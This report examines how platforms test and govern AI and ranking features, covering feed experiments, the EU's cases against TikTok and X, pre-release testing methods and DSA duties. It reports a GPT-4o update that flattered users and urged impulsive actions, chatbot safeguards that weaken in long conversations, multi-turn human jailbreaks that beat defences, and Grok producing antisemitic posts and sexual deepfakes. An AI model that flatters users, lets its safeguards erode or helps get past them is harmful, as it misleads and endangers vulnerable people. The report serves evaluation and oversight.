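During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. Some users saw the newest posts first. Others saw fewer reshared posts, or less from sources that agreed with them. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, according to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

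A later paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), suggests one reason. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned American X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. This small shift would move someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

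The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected wellbeing or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters). Still, the result is a good argument for getting the default right from the start, because turning the algorithm off later may not undo what the feed has already changed.

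Other researchers have left the algorithm on and changed what it promotes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. Seeing fewer also reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. The changes had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

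In the largest of these independent trials, Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, affective polarisation fell by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations, and wellbeing did not change. People rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse. They spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a platform can't assume that its existing ranking is best for business. The extension they used worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a full redesign could have larger effects.

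Ranking can therefore change political feelings a little, and none of these trials found that it changed wellbeing. But the trials studied adults and mostly concerned politics, so they provide almost no evidence of how hundreds of videos on dieting or despair affect a vulnerable teenager, which is the main worry behind Europe's case against TikTok.

### The European Commission's findings against TikTok

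The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission has not made a final decision on any of the three. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

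In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It alleged that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that this was a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

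July's findings concerned the recommendation of children's videos to other users. Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok may then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission wants minors' posts to be visible by default only to people they have accepted, and wants TikTok to stop recommending those posts to anyone else in the For You feed.

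The European Commission's November findings address ranking most directly. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

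TikTok had already identified part of the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, where it acknowledged that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may affect wellbeing even when every video is allowed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds several weaknesses in how the assessment handles this risk. TikTok rated a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, scoring it medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The assessment contains little about what users see after a first distressing video. To support the lower score, TikTok cited figures on its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but those figures don't measure whether it also reduced the repetition of videos it permits.

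This criticism is strong because anyone can check it against TikTok's published assessment. The Commission's own tests are harder to judge. Officials told reporters that they keep their methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is understandable but means outsiders can't repeat the tests. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In a statement that Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reproduces, the company also says it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them direct control over what they see.

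### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on what users say they want. In Maya's example, setting the weight on watching to zero gives the recipe 1.8 points and the diet clip −0.5. This change comes closest to designing the hazard out. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would similarly forbid platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children. But none of the experiments on X, Facebook or Reddit isolated viewing time, so its effect on distressing content can still only be inferred.

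Some evidence supports ranking by stated preference. When Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed from the tweets that people said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. It may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, and no one in the study actually used it. Ranking by stated preference also needs a second safeguard, because a girl with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more diet videos.

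A platform could lower the scores of videos that repeat a sensitive theme, as X already does for authors who appear repeatedly in a feed. If each further diet clip counted for half as much as the one before, Maya's second would fall from 5.1 points to 2.55, and the recipe, at 4.2, would come next. The software would first have to recognise the theme, and it may confuse a video that glamorises starvation with one about recovering from it.

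TikTok uses a safeguard of this kind, called dispersion, but does not disclose how much repetition it allows. The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. Computer Weekly reports that Amnesty International has also found that TikTok still shows vulnerable users videos that normalise self-harm and despair.

TikTok probably has the best data on whether such limits work. Martin describes an internal review, obtained by Bloomberg, showing that the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. TikTok had been showing him one video after another about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the videos caused his death or that the changes would have prevented it. But comparing so large a control group with other users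 should show how much the changes reduced repetition, and TikTok ought to publish the result. Control groups are a sound way to test a safeguard, but a company should not leave children in one once it has good reason to think the safeguard protects them.

The evidence suggests that user controls have little lasting effect. According to the Commission, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while because the system gives more weight to viewing time. A reset clears Maya's history but doesn't change how the system ranks clips, so the feed will narrow again if she pauses on the next few about dieting. A more useful reset would let her exclude dieting until she chose to allow it again.

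A feed without profiling, such as a chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows, removes the predictions. In the study by Milli and colleagues, that kind of feed contained less anger than the engagement ranking. But switching to one on X didn't improve users' wellbeing, and it won't help someone who already follows twenty dieting accounts. It also makes an app much less appealing if people open it to discover videos by strangers. Platforms should offer it, but it can't be the main protection for children.

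Breaks limit how long people scroll but leave the ranking unchanged, so when Maya comes back after a break, the diet clips will still be at the top. The Commission says that TikTok's screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants effective breaks, including at night. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also recommend turning off autoplay (Verfassungsblog, 2026). These measures make it easier to stop scrolling, and few children would miss autoplay.

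### When does a platform "release" a feed?

A feed changes all the time, often without any announcement, unlike features with a launch date, such as a new sticker tool or the reward scheme in TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. Narayanan notes that Twitter kept its ranking weights outside the main code because staff adjusted them so often, and that it had changed the published weights within weeks of releasing them. Staff can also alter the weights in X's newer system while it runs, according to the developer site nisalrenuja. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Musk's promise in January 2026 to republish the code every four weeks with notes on what had changed, which gives some idea of how often it changes.

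Even if the code stays the same, the feed changes when the company retrains the model on recent behaviour, when a new dieting trend produces thousands of videos, or when a user's habits shift. Narayanan argues that training data usually affects a recommender's behaviour more than the choice of algorithm does. A test in January may therefore reveal little about the feed in March.

Platforms should treat a few kinds of change to a recommender system as releases that need a full assessment first: adding a signal such as viewing time, greatly increasing the weight of an existing one, or opening the feed to a new group such as children. Requiring this for every adjustment would be unworkable and would delay safety fixes. For everything else, the platform could set fixed limits that each retrained version must meet before it replaces the last. For example, an automated test account could watch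 every diet clip to the end for an hour, and the new version would fail if more than ten of the next hundred videos were about dieting.

Test accounts behave more simply than people, so the platform would also have to measure repetition in real feeds. The Commission's request that TikTok test its algorithm regularly fits this approach. The limits should be public, because a company that can change them privately will be tempted to raise them when viewing time falls.

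## How can a feature be tested before release, and what do the tests miss?

A platform can find many of an AI feature's faults before launch. But a test reveals only the kinds of fault it was designed to detect, and only if they are common enough to turn up. A sound programme therefore combines several methods, from standard lists of questions to trials with real users, and includes plans for handling the faults they all miss.

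### From a stated purpose to a staged rollout

Suppose a messaging app wants to offer a homework chatbot to everyone aged 13 and over. The team starts by writing down what the chatbot is for and who will use it. Some users will be under 13 despite the age limit, some will write in Polish or Tamil, and some will soon ask about their parents' divorce. This description determines which evidence is relevant, though it provides no evidence about the chatbot itself.

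The team then lists what could go wrong for each group of users, how badly and how often. Good sources include complaints about the app's earlier features, child psychologists, the staff who handle abuse reports, and teenagers. Each harm on the list needs at least one test, and any harm left off will probably go untested.

The team should also set its pass marks before it sees the results. It might require the chatbot to offer suitable help in at least 99% of conversations where a teenager hints at suicide, and to refuse no more than 2% of harmless questions. Without the second mark, the chatbot could pass by refusing almost everything. If the team sets no marks in advance and the chatbot scores 96% a week before launch, the team is likely to decide that 96% is enough.

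Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the replies, are usually the cheapest tests to run. The team can use their failure rates to compare two models, or this month's version with last month's. Many benchmarks use single questions, and public benchmarks may be in the model's training data. The team has to run them on the whole feature, including its system prompt and filters.

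Red-teaming shows whether someone trying to break the chatbot can do it, and how. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Technology Coalition, an industry body, explains that expert testers working by hand can discover new kinds of attack, but that their results are generally not statistically representative. Automated attacks cover far more prompts but are worse at finding anything new.

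The number of failures is easy to misread. The Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs is a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million, and that a rising count may only mean that the testers have improved. The Coalition's members are technology companies with an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is right. The most useful product of red-teaming for the team is a list of attacks that worked, with a fix for each.

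Multi-turn tests run whole conversations, usually with a second model playing the user. They matter because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

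In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues found that people who could spread an attack over several messages got past models' defences more than 70% of the time. The same defences had reported failure rates below 10% against automated single-message attacks. Part of the difference may be that people are more inventive than attack software, and the models tested are now old. Even so, a chatbot that scores well on single prompts may not do as well late in a long conversation.

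A model simulating a fourteen-year-old user may describe feelings more clearly than a real teenager would, and it doesn't reproduce weeks of late-night use. A pilot with real people can partly fill these gaps. A few hundred volunteers, with their parents' consent where necessary, could use the chatbot for a month while the team studies what they ask, what they misunderstand and whether they start to depend on it. But such a group is too small to reveal rare harms and can't include teenagers in crisis.

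In a staged rollout, the platform releases the chatbot to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then 20%, and stops if any measurement goes outside the limits it has set. If it chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with users who don't have the chatbot yet, and any difference between the groups is good evidence of the chatbot's effects in ordinary use. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm being measured to appear. Offensive replies may show up within hours, but emotional dependence takes weeks to develop.

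Finally, the platform needs to be able to withdraw the chatbot. That requires a working copy of the previous version, a way to switch the feature off for one age group or country, and a named person with the authority to do so at any time. Withdrawal can hurt people who have become attached to a chatbot, as happened with Replika's users when the company removed erotic role-play. This is another reason to find problems while only a few people have access.

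### How much can a clean test prove?

Even if the homework chatbot gets through 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous reply, it could still give many after release.

Call the chance of a dangerous reply in any one conversation *p*. If the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

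(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a chatbot completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations a day, up to 10,000 of them could go wrong.

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day, at 10 million conversations |
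|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about one in 630. By the same formula, the search engine that wanted no more than one wrong drug dose in 1.8 million summaries would have to check about 5.4 million summaries and find them all correct.

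A platform can learn much more from the same number of tests by choosing the conversations well. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in danger, or 10,000 conversations a day. If all 3,000 tests simulate users in danger and the chatbot passes every one, the bound of one failure in 1,000 applies to those 10,000 conversations, and the possible failures fall to ten a day. The platform would still need other tests for other harms.

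The formula also works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the chatbot never fails in short conversations but fails in 10% of very long ones, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall failure rate is 2% × 10%, or one in 500. If the team tested only short conversations, it would see no failures however many it ran. After 3,000 tests, it would report a bound of one in 1,000, while 20,000 conversations a day went wrong.

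Near-copies cause a similar problem. A team might write 30 scenarios and have a model reword each one a hundred times. If all the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests may carry little more information than 30, and the bound for 30 tests is one in ten. The bound also doubles if the model that judges the replies misses half of the dangerous ones.

Testing is still useful despite these limits, because a serious fault is often common enough to appear in the first few hundred conversations. Liao and colleagues found many harmful replies to suicidal users in only 960 simulated conversations. A test that finds no faults is much harder to interpret than one that does, so a company that publishes such a result should also publish the number of tests, how it chose them and who or what judged them.

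### Do existing standards set pass marks?

Official guidance mostly instructs companies to choose their own pass mark. The most detailed standards for children's use of generative AI are the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), which cover schools and colleges in England. Under these standards, suppliers should state each product's purpose and the age of its learners, and review that statement when they add a feature. They should complete "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test again before they release a new version or model. Filtering has to work throughout a conversation, in several languages and with common misspellings.

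The Department for Education doesn't define "sufficient" or set a failure rate that would keep a product out of the classroom, but many of its expectations are specific enough to test. A chatbot should avoid statements such as "I think", and should not flatter or give full solutions until the learner has made a real attempt. The software should detect signs of distress, including sudden increases in night-time use. A supplier could quickly turn each of these into a test, though it would still have to decide how many failures to accept. The department's standards are aimed at suppliers to schools, so a chatbot that a child uses in a messaging app at home is outside their main purpose.

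The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which has four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises companies to identify a system's risks in the setting where it is used, measure them and act on the results. It expressly lets companies decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is closer to what a platform needs. Launched in 2024, it studies complete applications at three levels: model tests, red-teaming, and field tests in which people use the application as they normally would. In one pilot task, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for withholding dangerous information. ARIA develops ways to measure risk but does not certify products.

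An independent auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Its requirements include assigning responsibility for AI, assessing its risks and its effects on people, and correcting problems, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certificate is therefore evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, and only indirect evidence that a particular chatbot is safe.

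The 2021 standard IEEE 2089 covers digital services that children are likely to use, whether or not they contain AI. It sets out steps for recognising that users are children, taking account of their needs and presenting terms they can understand. It predates ChatGPT and has no tests for a model's output.

Some benchmarks use numerical grades. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024 to test models with single prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including child sexual exploitation and self-harm. A system earned the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its replies broke the rules. This target is clear, but the benchmark doesn't cover long conversations, and a failure rate low enough for mild insults could be far too high for advice on suicide.

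Recent child-safety benchmarks are more useful for ranking products than for deciding whether to release them. In a tenth of its conversations with suicidal users, the best product in the tests by Liao and colleagues behaved harmfully at least five times. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it ranked first, but few parents would consider it good enough, even allowing for strict scoring.

The lack of official pass marks has a fair reason, since the right mark depends on what a feature does and who uses it. A standard could still require each company to set its marks before testing, explain them and publish them with the results. This would at least prevent companies from choosing a mark after seeing the score.

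### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how a feature can pass almost every check and still be unfit for release. The new version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

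OpenAI had used most of the methods described above. It ran the new version on test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users but included some questions about suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, which compared a small number of people using the new version with people using the old one. Those using the new version seemed to like it.

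Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch warned that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as flattery, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. It launched the model on the basis of good test results despite the testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

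The flattery probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked useful alone. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering answers more highly, so a test of whether people like a model will tend to count flattery as an improvement. OpenAI used thumbs-up data to train the update and then looked at similar data when deciding whether to release it, so the test shared the training's bias. Running the test on ten times as many people would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the larger sample would have had the same bias.

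By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing the update worked well, but the rollout protected few people because it had reached everyone within about a day. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer users while the complaints came in.

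OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. It said it had learned that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and that it would announce even subtle updates.

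This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check most of it. It is believable partly because it includes the unflattering admission that staff raised doubts before the launch and managers went ahead. The new commitments are sensible but set no pass mark, so the outcome still depends largely on who decides and how much pressure they are under to release.

### Who reviews the risks?

For years, teams of human reviewers at Meta examined new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, asking whether they might invade privacy, harm children or spread toxic content. NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

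Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the steps the team must take to address them, and the team confirms before launch that it has taken those steps. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Previously, a feature could not reach billions of users until human reviewers had approved it.

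Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said in an internal announcement that its headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

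Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to NPR. But Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people check it.

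A good questionnaire could ensure that every team answers the same questions, including teams whose small changes might otherwise get little review. But the software's assessment would depend mainly on what the team reports. If OpenAI's staff had completed a questionnaire for the GPT-4o update, they would probably have described better use of feedback and newer data, and those answers would not have suggested that the model would flatter users.

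Human review can also fail. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the chatbot standards that allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Meta could settle much of the argument over automated review by having people assess a random sample of the same cases, without seeing the software's decisions, and publishing how often they disagreed with it. It should report the results for children's features separately, because frequent agreement on minor changes, such as button colours, would otherwise hide mistakes that affect teenagers.

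### Tests that the law forbids

Intentionally generating a sexual image of a child is illegal in the United States, even to test whether an image generator can produce one, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026). Developers also can't normally view or train on existing abuse images, but they can use hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, to find copies in their data. The hotlines that collect reports can hold the images but can't generate new ones to test a model. The police are allowed to do both, but they may lack the money or technical skill.

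Many developers therefore test with harmless substitutes, and others don't test for this at all. Kale and colleagues, for example, trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none that showed both. The models could still produce blond people in glasses. Another study they cite used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and found that models could produce children wearing glasses even after researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data.

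These experiments support Thorn's warning that models can combine concepts they learned separately. But experiments with substitutes can't show whether a particular platform's filters would stop a real offender's request. A newer approach checks a model for harmful abilities without producing any images, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026). That could avoid the legal problem when testing the model, but the platform would still have to test its filters.

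British law has created the same difficulty. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can make child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds criminal images online and works to remove them, explains in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that even a careful tester could commit an offence by inadvertently producing such an image.

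In Britain, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, let ministers create a legal defence for people they authorise to test technology for these purposes. The defence covers many offences, including making a fake intimate image of an adult. Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

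The act protects testers only once ministers have made regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorised each tester. The regulations can set conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The UK government left these details out of the act because the technology changes quickly. The scheme permits testing but does not require it, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought more was needed.

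American researchers and companies have asked for something similar. Stanford researchers recommended that Congress shield companies from prosecution when they test their models in this way, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks the states to give "good-faith" protection to work to prevent abuse images.

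Testing calls for caution because each test may create the material the law exists to prevent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that generating a new image can itself victimise somebody again. The work can also traumatise testers, and a loosely written exemption for testing could give offenders an excuse. Authorising a small number of testers, under conditions, deals with these risks better than a general exemption would. The conditions could forbid the use of real children's faces, require testers to report and then securely delete what they produce, and limit how much of it each tester has to see.

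A platform can legally run many tests without permission. Before X added Grok's image editor, for example, its staff could have uploaded ordinary photos of consenting adult colleagues and asked Grok to show them in bikinis. They would have discovered most of what went wrong without breaking any law on abuse images.

### What monitoring finds after release

A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000. If the feature handles 10 million conversations a day, the fault will occur about ten times on the first day. Monitoring after release is therefore the only practical way to find most rare failures, and it works only if the platform can recognise them among millions of ordinary conversations.

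It can also reveal effects that develop slowly. OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). A four-week pilot can't show what happens in the sixth month, or how a chatbot affects someone who starts using it at twelve and is still using it at fifteen.

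People also find uses that the team didn't expect. OpenAI wrote that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. If a homework chatbot is busiest at midnight, its stated purpose no longer matches how people use it, and the team has to return to the first step and list the harms again.

Tests before release also miss problems that arise later. Offenders share new ways of getting past filters, and a safeguard that worked at launch may stop working when the company replaces the model or connects the feature to another product. The Technology Coalition recommends using attacks found after launch in the next round of red-teaming.

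A platform can learn a lot without staff reading everyone's conversations. The Department for Education expects school products to record how long each learner uses them and to look for repeated refusals to end a session. A platform could track similar figures for whole age groups, and compare early users with those still waiting for the feature. If talk of self-harm increased in both groups, the chatbot would be a less likely cause. The platform loses that comparison once everyone has the feature, which is a reason not to rush the last stage of a rollout.

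Automatic monitoring that uses the same classifier as the tests will miss some of the same things. If the software doesn't recognise a teenager's hint, her conversation won't appear in the statistics, and she may not press a report button. Trained reviewers should therefore read a small random sample of conversations, with names removed and with users' knowledge. Schools, doctors and children's charities also need a direct way to report problems, since they may hear about a harmful conversation before the platform does.

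Each confirmed failure should become a test for the next version. The platform should keep some of these tests from the people who train the model, or a later version may pass because it was trained on them.

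## What must platforms assess before launch in the European Union?

In the European Union, the largest platforms must assess the risks of some new features before releasing them, but they don't need anyone to approve the assessment first. This duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds bans and labelling rules for AI, but most platform features fall outside its strictest requirements.

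### Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. There were 28 designated services at the end of August 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

Article 34 requires each designated service to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, related systems such as its algorithms, and how people use it. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence, along with harm to public health, children, and physical and mental well-being. If a designated social network wanted to add a tool that turns any photo into a short video, it would have to assess whether people could use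 the tool to make illegal sexual videos, invade someone's privacy, fake a candidate's speech or humiliate a classmate.

Companies must carry out the assessment at least once a year and before deploying any function that is "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The second duty matters more for AI features, because a yearly assessment may come eleven months after a launch.

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks they find. Its examples include redesigning a feature, testing and adapting algorithms, checking users' ages and marking deepfakes. Neither article defines an acceptable level of risk, so each company decides this itself unless the Commission objects.

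Each company must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor finds faults, the company has a month to explain how it will fix them or why it won't. The company sends its risk assessment to the Commission as soon as it is finished, but can wait up to three months after receiving the audit to publish it. The public may therefore not learn how a company assessed a new feature until long after people have started using it.

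The maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, as Stokel-Walker notes, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and has fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products.

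### Who decides that an impact is "critical"?

The DSA doesn't define a critical impact. In practice, the company first decides whether a feature is likely to have one, because it knows about the feature before anyone else. The Commission can disagree later, and the EU's courts make the final decision.

The wording of Article 34 gives companies some room to avoid the duty. It refers to a critical impact on the risks "identified pursuant to this Article", meaning those the company's own assessments have found or should have found. A company that has never listed sexual deepfakes as a risk might argue that its new image editor has no critical impact on any identified risk. The argument is weak because the company had a duty to look for that risk, but the Commission may need a long investigation to defeat it.

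A product team has an incentive to decide that a new feature's impact won't be critical. A critical rating means more work and perhaps a later launch, whereas wrongly avoiding one brings no penalty unless the Commission investigates. Some cases are easy to judge, such as a new button colour, which isn't critical, or a tool that lets strangers edit a teenager's photos, which is. A new model behind an existing chatbot is harder, because it may change thousands of behaviours slightly and one of them badly. The Commission could make the duty to assess features before launch harder to avoid by asking companies to write down, before each AI launch, why they consider the impact critical or not.

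### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, the Commission first enforced the duty to assess a feature before launch. TikTok had just released TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. The app's rewards programme gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme would encourage compulsive use, especially among children.

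On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment for the rewards programme. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme throughout the EU. TikTok objected that the rewards were not available to under-18s and that it limited how much viewing could earn points each day. On 24 April TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme.

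The case ended on 5 August 2024, after 105 days, when the Commission accepted TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The promise is legally binding, so TikTok could be fined for breaking it. Cnam's *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework* lists the case as closed.

The Commission got this result quickly, but in unusually favourable circumstances. The programme had reached only two EU countries and was easy to remove without changing the main app. TikTok had also failed to hand over an assessment, so the Commission didn't have to argue about the quality of one. Because the case ended with a promise, the Commission never formally decided whether TikTok had broken the law, and no court considered what "critical" means.

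### The Commission's case on Grok

The European Commission opened its case on Grok on 26 January 2026, about a month after X let users edit other people's photos with it. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* (2026), the main questions are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including illegal sexual images, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, and whether it sent the Commission a separate risk assessment for those functions before deploying them.

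The legal grounds are Articles 34 and 35, and Article 42, which covers reporting. According to the full announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission also extended a 2023 investigation into X's recommender system to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok. The Commission had been asking about Grok before the image scandal. In September 2025 it sent X questions that covered antisemitic posts the chatbot had made that summer.

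heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the Commission relied on the DSA because the AI Act, which was only partly in force, gave it no direct way to act against Grok. The Commission would have found it much harder to act against a chatbot on its own website, but the company had built Grok into X, which the DSA already covered.

None of X's first three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", and that X had to assess it in either case. That reading fits the wording of Article 34. X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but if a platform could leave out any feature built by a sister company, it could avoid the duty by reorganising itself.

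The missing assessment may be the easiest part of the case to prove. The Commission would have to show that X deployed the functions without a prior assessment and that a critical impact was likely, but not how many people were harmed. Whether the impact was likely depends on what X could have foreseen, and this misuse was easy to predict. It is harder to decide whether X's safeguards were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", because X can point to the filters it had and to users who worked to get past them.

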